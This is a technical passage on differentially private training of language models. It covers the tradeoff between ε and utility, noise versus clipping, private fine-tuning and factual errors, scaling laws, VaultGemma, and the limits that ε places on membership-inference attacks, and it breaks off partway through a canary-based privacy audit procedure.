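On news topics, Gemma lost 5.2 points between no privacy and ε = 8, and another 0.3 points between ε = 8 and ε = 3. The other rows look much the same, and between 83% and 95% of the loss at ε = 3 is already present at ε = 8. Scores rise with ε in every row, so the effect of ε is probably real, but it is small compared with the loss from training privately at all. VaultGemma's inference scores need to be read separately, since guessing gets a third of the answers right.

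In 2023 *How to DP-fy ML* described an ε of around 10 as a sweet spot for keeping complex models useful, but said the formal guarantee at that level looks dubious. These results give little reason to stay near 10 when fine-tuning on tasks like these. Choosing an ε of 3 instead of 8 loses at most 3.3 points in the table and lowers the cap on an observer's odds ratio from about 2,981 to about 20. Going from 3 to 8 would cut the company's noise by only 29%.

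### Loss from clipping and loss from noise

DP-SGD can reduce a model's utility through noise, which depends on ε, and through clipping, which does not. Noise partly cancels over a run, but clipping distorts the gradient in the same way every time. Suppose a batch has ten messages, and along one direction nine have a gradient of +1 and one has a gradient of −12. Their average is −0.3. With a clipping norm of C = 1, the −12 becomes −1 and the average becomes +0.8, so the update goes the wrong way. Increasing ε only reduces the noise, so it doesn't correct this error. A larger C would, but the noise grows in proportion to C.

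To separate the effects of clipping and noise, the same researchers trained each model three ways with otherwise identical settings: without clipping or noise, with clipping at C = 1 only, and with clipping plus the noise for ε = 5. Across four models and three tasks, clipping alone never lowered a score by more than 0.2 points and usually raised it. Adding noise lowered all twelve scores, by between 7 and 41 points. On inference, Gemma-2-2B scored 86.5% with neither, 86.3% with clipping alone and 73.8% with both. LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 78.8%, 80.7% and 47.4%.

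In this setting, nearly all of the utility loss came from noise. Clipping may have done little harm partly because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient, so shrinking all the gradients changes little. Clipping could reduce utility more where a few unusual records carry information that the model needs, but these three tasks would not show that.

The comparison also showed that the choice of settings mattered more than ε. At ε = 5, VaultGemma scored 47.8% on news topics with the settings shared by all the models and 83.3% with settings chosen for it, a difference of 35.5 points. Raising ε from 3 to 8 gained 1.4 points.

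### Epsilon of 1 and 4

Two papers from 2021 showed that private fine-tuning of language models is practical. Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, updated all of a model's parameters and introduced ghost clipping, which avoids storing a separate gradient for each example. Yu and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, added noise only to small trainable modules such as LoRA matrices. At ε = 6.7, they reached 83.5% accuracy on MNLI with RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and 87.8% with RoBERTa-large, which reaches 90.2% without privacy.

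More recent work uses smaller values of ε. In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base at ε = 4 and ε = 1, again with one example as the privacy unit. They set δ to 10⁻⁶ for MNLI and 10⁻⁵ for the other datasets. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on SST-2, where the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Adapters are small extra layers inserted into a frozen network.

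| Method | SST-2, ε = 4 | SST-2, ε = 1 | MNLI, ε = 4 | MNLI, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 75.9 | 75.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| LoRA | 88.8 | 86.9 | 43.3 | 34.2 |
| Adapters | 89.1 | 86.2 | 75.7 | 72.4 |
| Subspace method | 93.2 | 93.3 | 86.8 | 86.5 |

Without privacy, the model scores 95.1% on SST-2 and 87.8% on MNLI. For the three standard methods, moving from ε = 4 to ε = 1 lowered scores by one to three points on SST-2, but LoRA's score dropped nine points on MNLI, to about the level of guessing. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, the score for adapters fell from 87.5% to 69.5%.

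These baselines look too weak to show how much utility must be lost at ε = 1. LoRA reaches 43.3% on MNLI at ε = 4, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 83.5% for the same model at ε = 6.7 five years earlier. The difference in ε cannot explain a gap of 40 points. Zheng and colleagues used batches of 32, which leaves a lot of noise on each average gradient. Their printed algorithm also divides the clipped sum by the batch size and then adds noise with the full standard deviation σC, which is 32 times what the guarantee needs. If the code does the same, this could account for much of the loss.

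The subspace method attacks the noise vector's length. It rests on the observation that fine-tuning moves the parameters mostly along a few directions.

1. Fine-tune briefly, and save the parameters at regular intervals.
2. Put the saved displacements from the starting point into a matrix, and use singular value decomposition to find the k directions that account for most of the movement. For SST-2, k is 32.
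3. In the main run, reduce each example's gradient to its k coordinates along those directions, clip it, sum and add noise.
4. Map the result back to the full set of parameters.

σ does not change, so neither does ε. But the noise now has 32 coordinates instead of 125 million, so its length falls by a factor of about 2,000. If the directions are good, the noise hardly matters, which would explain why the bottom row of the table barely changes with ε.

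When Zheng and colleagues found the directions privately, with ε = 3 for the first stage and ε = 1 for the second, SST-2 accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 78.9% and MNLI accuracy to 35.8%. The scores in the table therefore seem to come from directions found without noise. If those directions came from the private data, the ε guarantee does not cover them. Taking the directions from a different public dataset is legitimate. With directions from IMDB, SST-2 accuracy was 90.1% at ε = 4, and with directions from SST-2, IMDB accuracy was 90.9%. These results beat LoRA by one or two points, a much smaller gain than the headline scores suggest, and the gain depends on having public data as similar to the private data as one set of film reviews is to another.

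None of these teams trained below ε = 1. The company would need seven times as much noise at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 1, so there is no reason to expect utility to keep falling as gradually as it does between ε = 8 and ε = 3.

### Factual errors

Thousands of examples share the pattern behind a topic label, but a fact may appear in only one or two, and DP-SGD limits the influence of those records most. A model can therefore keep its classification score but lose accuracy on facts, which matters to a company that uses it to draft replies about specific orders and dates.

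Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured this loss with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data stops in 2020. They fine-tuned it on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on artificial intelligence and 231 on science from after that date, then had it write articles from their titles. A second language model split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. Batches had 4,096 sequences, δ was n^(−1.1), and the main text gives a 512-token sequence as the privacy unit, although an appendix also describes it as a whole document. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supports.

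| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

The private models score only a few points lower than the non-private ones, but fine-tuning had added only four or five points. At ε = 16 the model kept less than a fifth of that gain on AI articles and about a third of it on science articles. At ε = 8 it did slightly worse on AI articles than the model that had never seen them, though that difference could be chance. The differences between private and non-private models are statistically significant except at ε = 16 on AI articles.

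Human readers saw a bigger difference. Graduate students rated claims from 30 AI articles by the non-private model and the ε = 16 model. Among the articles where the automatic score was high for both models, the students found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the ε = 16 model's.

Private fine-tuning did not damage what GPT-J already knew. On 250 articles from its pretraining data, the private and non-private versions made errors at about the same rate. The extra errors are confined to new facts, where the private models make false statements when they could have been vague. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a mechanism. They found that the private models' predictions included more plausible next words, and that the number rose as ε fell. In a toy model that predicts each word from the one before, adding noise to the word counts gave probability to word pairs that never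 occurred in the data, and false statements increased with the noise. Noise in a language model's gradients may have the same effect, though the toy model cannot prove that.

Perplexity, the usual metric, would not have shown any of this. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On many science topics, the model trained at ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the non-private model but made fewer correct claims.

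On the AI articles, 43.2% of claims from VaultGemma, which was privately pretrained at ε = 2, were supported, compared with 51.9% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. On science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as the 39.1% of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles.

### Facts at very large epsilon

Another experiment by Ramesh and colleagues reaches values of ε far above 10. They invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y", with five facts at each of six frequencies from once to 60 times per epoch, and trained the small model GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs. The clipping norm stayed at 1 while σ varied:

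| σ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1,311 | 108 | 30 | 13 | 6 |

A tenfold increase in noise lowers ε by a factor of more than 200, a similarly disproportionate drop to the one in the company's run. Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per epoch. For ε = 1,311, the paper gives two thresholds for learning a fact, 7 and 30 appearances per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 total appearances.

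The privacy guarantee allows the model to learn a fact that occurs 60 times. If each copy is a separate record, group privacy weakens ε = 13 to 780 for all 60 together, which is practically no protection. The noise in this set-up kept the model from learning the fact, and a run with much larger batches might learn it at the same ε. Even with a very large ε, a model can fail to learn rare facts, so a team that wants it to learn a fact many customers mention cannot count on that without testing.

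### A floor on the noise

ε grows quickly at low noise, and a team that lets it grow can't always rely on the remaining noise for worst-case protection. Ertan and van Dijk proved that this protection requires σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) for an epoch of M steps.

The proof compares a dataset containing the record in question, whose gradient has the full clipping length, with a neighbouring dataset that has a blank in its place. The observer sees every noisy update and knows the size of each batch and the sum of all its clipped gradients except the record's. The observer subtracts what they know and is left with M noise values, one of which is shifted upwards by 1/σ standard deviations if the record is real.

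The observer then checks whether the largest number exceeds 1/σ, as in Chua and colleagues' test for shuffling. The largest of M noise values rarely exceeds √(2 ln M), so a shift at least that big tends to stand out. With the company's 100 steps per epoch, the threshold for σ is 0.33. Below it, this test finds a real record at least half the time and raises a false alarm at most 13% of the time, and a better test exists. Under Poisson sampling, the observer's guaranteed advantage is multiplied by 1 − 1/e, the share of records that enter at least one batch in an epoch.

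Every σ in the company's table is above 0.33, so the bound doesn't rule out any setting the company might reasonably use. The formal guarantee is already very weak at σ = 0.33. Ertan and van Dijk calculated that ε for shuffled training exactly at their threshold is at least 22 after one epoch on AG News and about 250 after 25 epochs.

They also trained models at the threshold to see how accurate they could be. A transformer with 136 million parameters, trained on AG News with batches of 128 and σ = 0.27, reached 82.6% after 25 epochs, compared with 91.4% without clipping or noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an image model fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. The gap was narrower with larger batches:

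| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2 | 43.4 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5 | 61.9 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5 | 48.3 |

The noise-to-batch ratio falls about twentyfold from the top row to the bottom one, which is consistent with the narrowing gap. The gap also narrows partly because the ordinary model takes few steps with large batches and has not learned much after 25 epochs.

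Ertan and van Dijk conclude that noise at the threshold limits accuracy however long the model trains, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. On AG News at batch size 128, accuracy was 74.7% after one epoch, 53.9% after ten and 82.6% after 25, which looks more like unstable training than a fixed limit. They tuned the learning rate and other settings without noise and reused them for the private runs, so tuning for private training would probably reduce the loss in accuracy. They also did not test clipping by itself.

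### What public pretraining contributes

On AG News, Gemma-2-2B, pretrained on public text, reached 87.1% after fine-tuning at ε = 3, while the transformer that Ertan and van Dijk trained from scratch reached 82.6% at an ε of about 250. Without privacy the two were much closer, at 92.6% and 91.4%. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differ in many ways, but the direction is what one would expect. A pretrained model has already learned the language and needs only small adjustments from the private data, so there is much less for the noise to hide.

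The experiment with invented capitals shows the same thing within a single setup. At ε = 1,311, a randomly initialized GPT-2 needed a fact to appear 30 times per epoch to learn it, and at every smaller ε it learned nothing. The pretrained GPT-2 still learned facts at ε = 30.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to this approach in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2024). The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Web text contains personal information that people never meant for this use, and a pretrained model can memorise it. Calling the final model private may then mislead the public and damage trust in differential privacy. They also doubt that the benchmarks show how well the approach works on sensitive data such as medical notes, which may look very different from anything on the web. The largest models are too big for people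 to run themselves, so using one may mean sending private data to another company.

Their doubt about benchmarks applies to most of the results above. AG News, MNLI and the film reviews have been online for years, so a model pretrained on web text may have seen them. If it has, its score after private fine-tuning partly reflects what it already knew. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this by using articles newer than GPT-J's pretraining data. They found that private fine-tuning kept only a small part of the gain, which is some evidence that the objection matters in practice.

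VaultGemma addresses the privacy half of the objection, since its pretraining data also has a guarantee. It did worse than Gemma-2-2B on every fine-tuning task, but it is also half the size and weaker without privacy. Steep losses can also occur without private pretraining. LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has ordinary pretraining, fell from 79.5% to 46.2% on the inference task at ε = 3, while Gemma-3-1B fell only from 80.6% to 72.0%.

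### What tuning costs

Good settings can improve utility more than a larger ε, but finding them takes trial runs, and each trial on private data reveals something about that data. Suppose the company tries ten learning rates, each with a full run of 1,000 steps at σ = 1, and keeps the best model. The privacy losses add at each Rényi order, exactly as if it had done one run of 10,000 steps. The best order drops from 8 to 4, where the total Rényi privacy loss is 3.63 and the conversion adds 3.09. The true guarantee is therefore ε ≈ 6.7, whereas accounting for only the winning run gives 2.1.

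To keep the total at 2.1, the company would have to raise σ to about 2.2 in all ten runs. That more than doubles the noise, a bigger change than going from ε = 9 to ε = 2. The search is worthwhile only if better settings improve utility more than the extra noise reduces it. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) showed that a company can reduce the privacy loss from tuning by drawing the number of trials at random and releasing only the best result. Tuning on similar public data adds no privacy loss.

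Published ε values often don't account for hyperparameter tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing* compared several configurations by validation score before its final runs, and calibrated the noise to the stated ε for each run separately. If the validation examples are as sensitive as the training examples, the true ε of the whole procedure is larger than the stated ε. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends stating whether a guarantee covers tuning.

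*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid separate trials by adjusting the settings during a single run. A second, small network monitors training and changes σ, along with a separate clipping norm for each pair of LoRA matrices. Its reward is the improvement in perplexity per unit of ε used. The team converted 101,766 records of hospital stays into paragraphs of about 400 tokens and fine-tuned models from GPT-2 small up to the seven-billion-parameter Mistral. Across more than 1,600 runs at various privacy budgets, perplexity was 5.4% lower on average than with seven other methods, and the runs needed 13% to 43% as many steps to match those methods' final quality.

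The method as described has two problems with its privacy accounting. First, the controller uses each batch's loss and spread of gradient lengths, before any noise is added, to choose the next σ and clipping norms. Private information can reach the model through those choices, but the accountant counts only the noisy gradients. Second, one record can shift all the LoRA pairs at once. With n pairs, each clipped to its own norm and given noise in proportion to that norm, the combined shift relative to the noise is √n times as large as for a single clipped gradient. With nine pairs, σ = 1 protects a record only as well as σ = 1/3 would with ordinary clipping. Khadangi and colleagues' formula for ε omits this correction. Until someone recomputes the guarantee, part of the improvement may come from weaker privacy than the stated ε implies.

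## Scaling experiments: when more data and larger batches can replace a larger epsilon

The fine-tuning experiments varied ε but kept the dataset and batch size fixed. A team that can collect more data or run larger batches can reduce the noise without changing ε, often by more than raising ε would.

The noise in the average gradient that the optimiser receives depends on the ratio σ/B, not directly on ε, and two runs with the same ε can have very different ratios. The table shows this for the company's 50,000 messages, with 1,000 steps, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a Rényi ε of 2.1 in every row.

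| Expected batch B | Sampling rate q | σ needed | Ratio σ/B | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0020 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.0013 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 65 | 0.0013 | 1,000 |

The first row has ten times as much noise on the average gradient as the last, so you cannot tell from ε = 2.1 alone which of these models would perform well.

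### Why larger batches help although they raise q

A larger batch includes each message more often, so the accountant demands a larger σ. The table suggests that this never cancels the benefit of dividing by a larger B. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, explained why. They scale the noisy sum by 1/q to estimate the gradient over the whole dataset, and split the variance of each coordinate into two parts:

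variance = Var(sampled sum)/q² + (σ/q)².

The first part comes from sampling a random subset of the data, and it always shrinks as q grows. The second comes from the privacy noise. Since q = B/N for a dataset of N records, σ/q is N times the noise-to-batch ratio σ/B.

In their proof, one record adds 1 to the sum with probability q and nothing otherwise. To keep ε and δ fixed over T steps, σ² has to grow at least in proportion to T. Once σ is that large, the noise hides whether the record took part in any particular step, and the output is nearly indistinguishable from one in which the record always adds q. Dividing the output by q gives an unsampled step with a shift of 1 and noise σ/q. In the limit of many steps, the guarantee therefore depends only on σ/q, so for a fixed guarantee the batch size doesn't affect the noise on the average gradient. The last two rows of the table have practically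 reached this limit. In the first row, σ is too small for the approximation, and the small batch has much more noise on its average gradient.

For a single step, Räisä and colleagues conjectured that σ/q also falls as q rises, provided ε and q are both at least 4δ, and Kalinin has since proved a condition that implies this. For step counts between these two cases, Räisä and colleagues have only numerical evidence that σ/q falls. They conclude that privacy amplification by sampling saves computation but does not improve the model.

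In the many-step limit, the ratio is approximately

σ/B ≈ √T/(N·μ),

where μ is the total shift that ε and δ allow, as in the Gaussian approximation used for fine-tuning. Doubling the dataset halves the noise. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles it, although the extra steps also give the model more chances to learn.

This argument assumes a fixed number of steps. If the amount of text processed is fixed instead, a larger batch means fewer steps, and eventually too few for the model to learn. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, trained a 30-million-parameter language model on 600 million tokens at ε = 8, with batches from 32 sequences (about 18,300 steps) to 16,384 (36 steps). The best batch size was 32 to 64 without privacy and 1,024 to 4,096 with it. Beyond that the loss rose again. The best optimiser also changed with the batch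 size, so comparing private optimisers at one batch size can be misleading.

Larger batches can also weaken privacy at other values of δ, even when the reported (ε, δ) stays the same. Suppose an observer guesses whether a message was in the training data, and is scored by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Under the Gaussian approximation, the best possible score is a few per cent for the company's batches of 50 and about 19% for the full-batch run, although both have ε = 2.1. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect at ε = 8 in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. For a given amount of computation, increasing the batch size beyond a certain point worsened both the predicted loss and this vulnerability. They advise teams to report the score alongside ε.

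### Measuring loss against the ratio

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. McKenna and colleagues built one for private training that covers any ε and any dataset size without a separate experiment for each combination. They trained models at chosen noise-to-batch ratios and did the privacy accounting afterwards.

The experiments used BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. The models trained on sequences of 512 tokens from a collection of about 3.3 billion words. Every run used 1,024 sequences per batch, a clipping norm of 1 and up to 128,000 steps of the Adam optimiser. The ratio took 18 values, from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) down to 2⁻²³ (about 10⁻⁷), and some runs used no noise, for comparison.

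To predict the loss for a given ε, dataset size and computing budget, they proceed as follows.

1. List the combinations of model size M, batch size B and steps T that use up the budget, counting 6·M·B·T·S operations for sequences of S tokens.
2. For each combination, have an exact accountant find the smallest ratio that meets ε at δ = 10⁻⁸.
3. Look up the loss measured at that model size, ratio and number of steps, interpolating between the experiments and extrapolating beyond 128,000 steps.
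4. Keep the combination with the lowest loss.

The batch in step 1 is hypothetical and can be hundreds of times larger than 1,024. The method assumes that only the ratio matters, because privacy noise is much larger than the sampling noise from drawing a batch. Gaponov and colleagues' measurements support this claim about relative size, since the privacy noise was 10 to 100 times their bound on the sampling noise at every batch size.

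McKenna and colleagues also fitted a formula. Their first attempt added a power of the ratio to the standard non-private law, and it failed at high noise because the loss follows an S-shaped curve as the ratio rises. The second attempt fitted better:

L = E + a/M^0.47 + b/n^0.12 + c·s(r)^0.95·M^0.07,

with s(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−(ln r + 8)/1.6)).

Here n is the number of training examples, r is the ratio, and E, a, b and c are fitted constants. The function s runs from 0 to 1 and reaches one half at a ratio of about 0.0003. At ratios well below 0.0003, reducing the noise further helps little. Noise hurts larger models slightly more because of the factor M^0.07, which makes the noise term about 38% higher for a model 100 times as large. McKenna and colleagues call the S-curve an unprincipled choice and used the interpolated measurements for their main results.

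### Ten times the data or sixteen times the epsilon

The table gives the lowest predicted loss for each dataset size and ε, assuming computation is increased until it no longer helps. A loss of 1.66 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five words, and a loss of 4.6 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100.

| Records | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
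|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Each value in the ε = 64 column is close to the value one row down in the ε = 4 column, where the dataset is ten times larger. A team with ten times as many records can therefore train at ε = 4 instead of 64 with almost no loss in utility. This follows from the formula for σ/B. At δ = 10⁻⁸, raising ε from 4 to 64 increases the allowed shift μ about tenfold, which has about the same effect on σ/B as ten times as much data. The method picks the same model, batch size and number of steps for 10 million records at ε = 64 as for 100 million at ε = 4.

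With a billion records, raising ε from 1 to 64 lowers the loss only from 1.36 to 1.20. Losses near 1.2 may be partly due to the limits of the experiments, since almost all of them come from the same 335-million-parameter model and about 10²³ operations.

The top rows probably understate the loss for a fixed dataset, such as 10 million sequences. The real runs made less than one pass over their text, but the best setting for 10 million records at ε = 64 would use each record about 4,300 times. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that their method better describes the case where each person supplies unlimited new text and the privacy guarantee covers the person.

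The assumption that only the ratio matters also failed in one test. With the smallest model and a ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, real batches of 128 reached a loss of 3.59, while batches of 8,192 reached 4.06. The difference remained after tuning the learning rate and after switching to separate training software, and its cause is unknown. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 behaved almost alike, which gives some reason to trust predictions for very large batches.

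### What extra computation buys

Without privacy, a common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, because extra computation helped more when used for larger batches than for a larger model. The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than one sized by the non-private rule. With 10²² operations, it had about 100 million parameters instead of about 10 billion. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against someone testing whether a record was used, the best settings were closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for training without noise.

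They compared their settings with three fixed designs at 10 million records and 10¹⁹ operations:

- a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, close to what the non-private rule suggests;
- a 41-million-parameter model with batches of 15,879;
- a 4.5-million-parameter model with batches of 283,061.

The largest model did very badly at most values of ε and recovered only when ε was large. No single design was best at every ε, so experiments that vary only ε, as most do, overstate how much privacy reduces utility at some values. The optimised settings matched the best of the three designs with a fifth of the computation, and matched the largest model with less than a hundredth.

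The point at which more computation stops helping depends on the amount of data and ε. With 100,000 records and ε = 1, the loss levels off after about 10¹⁶ operations, while with 100 million records it keeps falling until about 5 × 10²¹. The company's numbers show why. At 1,000 steps, raising ε from 2.1 to 9.1 lowers σ/B from 0.0020 to 0.0012, and raising the batch from 500 to 5,000 at ε = 2.1 lowers it to 0.0013. Doing both lowers it to 0.0004, about half of what the two separate effects would give if they multiplied. With a small batch, σ is already so low that reducing it further raises ε steeply, so a larger ε helps little. With a large batch, σ/B has reached a limit that depends only on ε, the number of steps and the dataset.

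More data also lowers the company's ratio. With ten times as many messages and the same batch of 500, the ratio would fall to 0.0013. If the batch also grew tenfold, the sampling rate and σ would stay the same and the ratio would fall to 0.0002, with no change in ε.

### VaultGemma's design

McKenna and colleagues estimated that a billion-parameter model would need text from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Google then used the scaling law to plan VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model that reached a smaller ε with more data, about 12.7 billion sequences. Training made four passes over the data, processing about 53 trillion tokens (some 53,000 per parameter) and using about 3 × 10²³ operations.

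*VaultGemma* refitted the law for this model family. For each model size and ratio, it fitted a parabola to the losses from seven runs with different learning rates and took the lowest point as the best rate. It also used five different training lengths to measure how the loss falls with the number of steps. It reports that the final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is a much stronger test of the law than a good fit to small models.

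To make room for a larger batch, the team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, which freed computation for more sequences per batch. Each update used 2,048 chips, with every core processing four sequences at a time for 64 rounds. An update could therefore hold 524,288 sequences, and the expected batch was 517,989. The size of a Poisson-sampled batch this large has a standard deviation of only about 720, so the spare room is nearly nine standard deviations. It adds just over 1% padding, consistent with the team's reported figure of under 2%. The team sampled the batches while loading the data, without the separate preparation step that Chua and colleagues had used, and data loading did not slow down noticeably.

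With so little noise, raising ε would have helped less than adding computation. Raising ε from 2 to 8 would have let the team lower σ by about 30%, according to an estimate based on the single most revealing step. Doubling the batch at ε = 2 would have lowered the noise-to-batch ratio by nearly half and doubled the computation.

### VaultGemma's scores

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. ARC-E contains easy school science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most likely ending to a passage, SIQA covers everyday social situations, and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

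| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* describes the model's utility as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. That is fair as a rough average but generous in places. On the six tests with scores for both VaultGemma and GPT-2, which was already six years old, each model scored higher on three. VaultGemma led by 0.2, 0.7 and 5.2 points, and GPT-2 by 2.5, 8.8 and 13.3. A gap in years also doesn't show how much the loss in utility varies between tests. VaultGemma is three points behind Gemma 3 on SIQA, but on TriviaQA it gets little more than a quarter as many answers right.

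Performance drops most on trivia, just as it did on rare facts in private fine-tuning. According to the announcement, VaultGemma essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but it can generally supply one that occurs in many.

Gemma 3 is an imperfect comparison because it was trained on different data. Ramesh and colleagues added Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's training mixture but has twice as many parameters. In their test of factual claims, Gemma 2 scored 50.3% on science articles and VaultGemma scored 39.5%. On older Wikipedia articles, Gemma 2 scored 28.7%, VaultGemma 22.0% and GPT-2 17.6%. Different training data therefore cannot explain most of the gap, although model size may explain some of it.

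### The memorisation test

The team also tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training text. They took about a million samples from across the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They counted a continuation as memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, while every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised a measurable share of the samples.

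This result is limited evidence about ε = 2 for two reasons. First, the training mixture could contain the same document up to seven times, and by group privacy seven identical sequences have a combined ε of up to 14. The test did not show whether such repeated text was at greater risk. Second, VaultGemma is a weaker model than the others, and the team did not include a non-private model of similar ability, which might also have memorised less.

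No open language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been pretrained entirely with differential privacy by late 2026. Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale in the June talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, then turned to fine-tuning Gemma models. New pretraining experiments have been far smaller. Gaponov and colleagues trained on about 586,000 sequences, and at a batch size of 1,024 their private model's loss was 6.33, compared with 4.82 for the same optimiser without privacy. According to McKenna and colleagues' table, at ε = 8 and this dataset size, more data would help far more than a better optimiser.

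## Attack experiments: what small and large epsilon values stop in practice

VaultGemma's memorisation test found no copied text, but it used only one way of querying the model. The privacy guarantee limits every attack, including untried ones. That limit is easiest to derive for membership inference, in which someone guesses whether a particular record was in the training data.

### The limit on any membership test

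Suppose someone has the company's finished model and wants to know whether a certain message was in its training data. Whatever method they use, some set S of training results leads them to answer yes. Their true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of a yes when the message was in the data, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. Their false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability of a yes when it was not, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The definition of differential privacy then becomes

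TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to the results that lead to a no, with the datasets swapped, gives a second limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Both hold however much computing power the attacker has and whatever else they know.

An attacker who wants to identify individuals needs a low FPR. If they test a million messages, of which 50,000 were in the training data, even an FPR of 0.1% produces 950 false positives. The table gives the highest possible TPR at that FPR, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

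| ε | Highest TPR allowed by ε alone | Highest TPR, Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | no useful limit (99.97%) | 7.7% |

At ε = 0.1, the attacker correctly accuses at most 56 messages alongside the 950 wrong ones, so at most about 5.5% of accusations are right, compared with 5% for random guessing. At ε = 2, up to 28% can be right. At ε = 8, the first inequality sets no limit because its bound on the true positive rate (TPR) exceeds 100%, and the second limits the TPR only to 99.97%.

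The last column is less pessimistic because it uses more than one (ε, δ) pair. The approximation uses the shift μ that matches the stated ε. Pure noise exceeds 3.09 standard deviations 0.1% of the time, so the best TPR is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 − μ. This is a reasonable estimate for runs with large batches, but not a guarantee.

Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, proved a limit on a membership inference attacker's advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) against Poisson-sampled DP-SGD without going through ε. The attacker chooses the whole dataset and one extra record, sees every noisy gradient, and guesses whether the extra record was included. They proved that the advantage is largest for the two one-dimensional distributions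 that the Rényi analysis also uses, then computed it numerically. For one run with ε = 4, the advantage is at most about 0.36, whereas the limit derived from ε alone is about 0.97.

A Rényi accountant also gives a cruder limit on an attacker's advantage with no extra work. If the total Rényi divergence of a run is R at any order above 1, the advantage is at most √(R/2). The company's run at σ = 1 has a divergence of 0.17 at order 2, which limits the advantage to 0.29. The limit from ε = 2.11 alone is 0.78.

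An attack with a low advantage can still seriously harm a few people. An attacker who identifies 1% of members with near certainty and learns nothing about the rest has an advantage of only about 0.01. Recent studies prefer the TPR at a low FPR because it reveals such attacks.

### From error rates to a lower bound on epsilon

A privacy audit uses the same inequalities in reverse. If an attack achieves error rates that the claimed ε rules out, the true ε must be larger.

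1. Choose a test record, known as a canary, and train many models, half with it and half without.
2. Give each model a score, such as its loss on the canary, and answer "included" when the score passes a threshold.
3. Count the false positives and false negatives, and replace each rate with the upper end of its confidence interval, to allow for luck.
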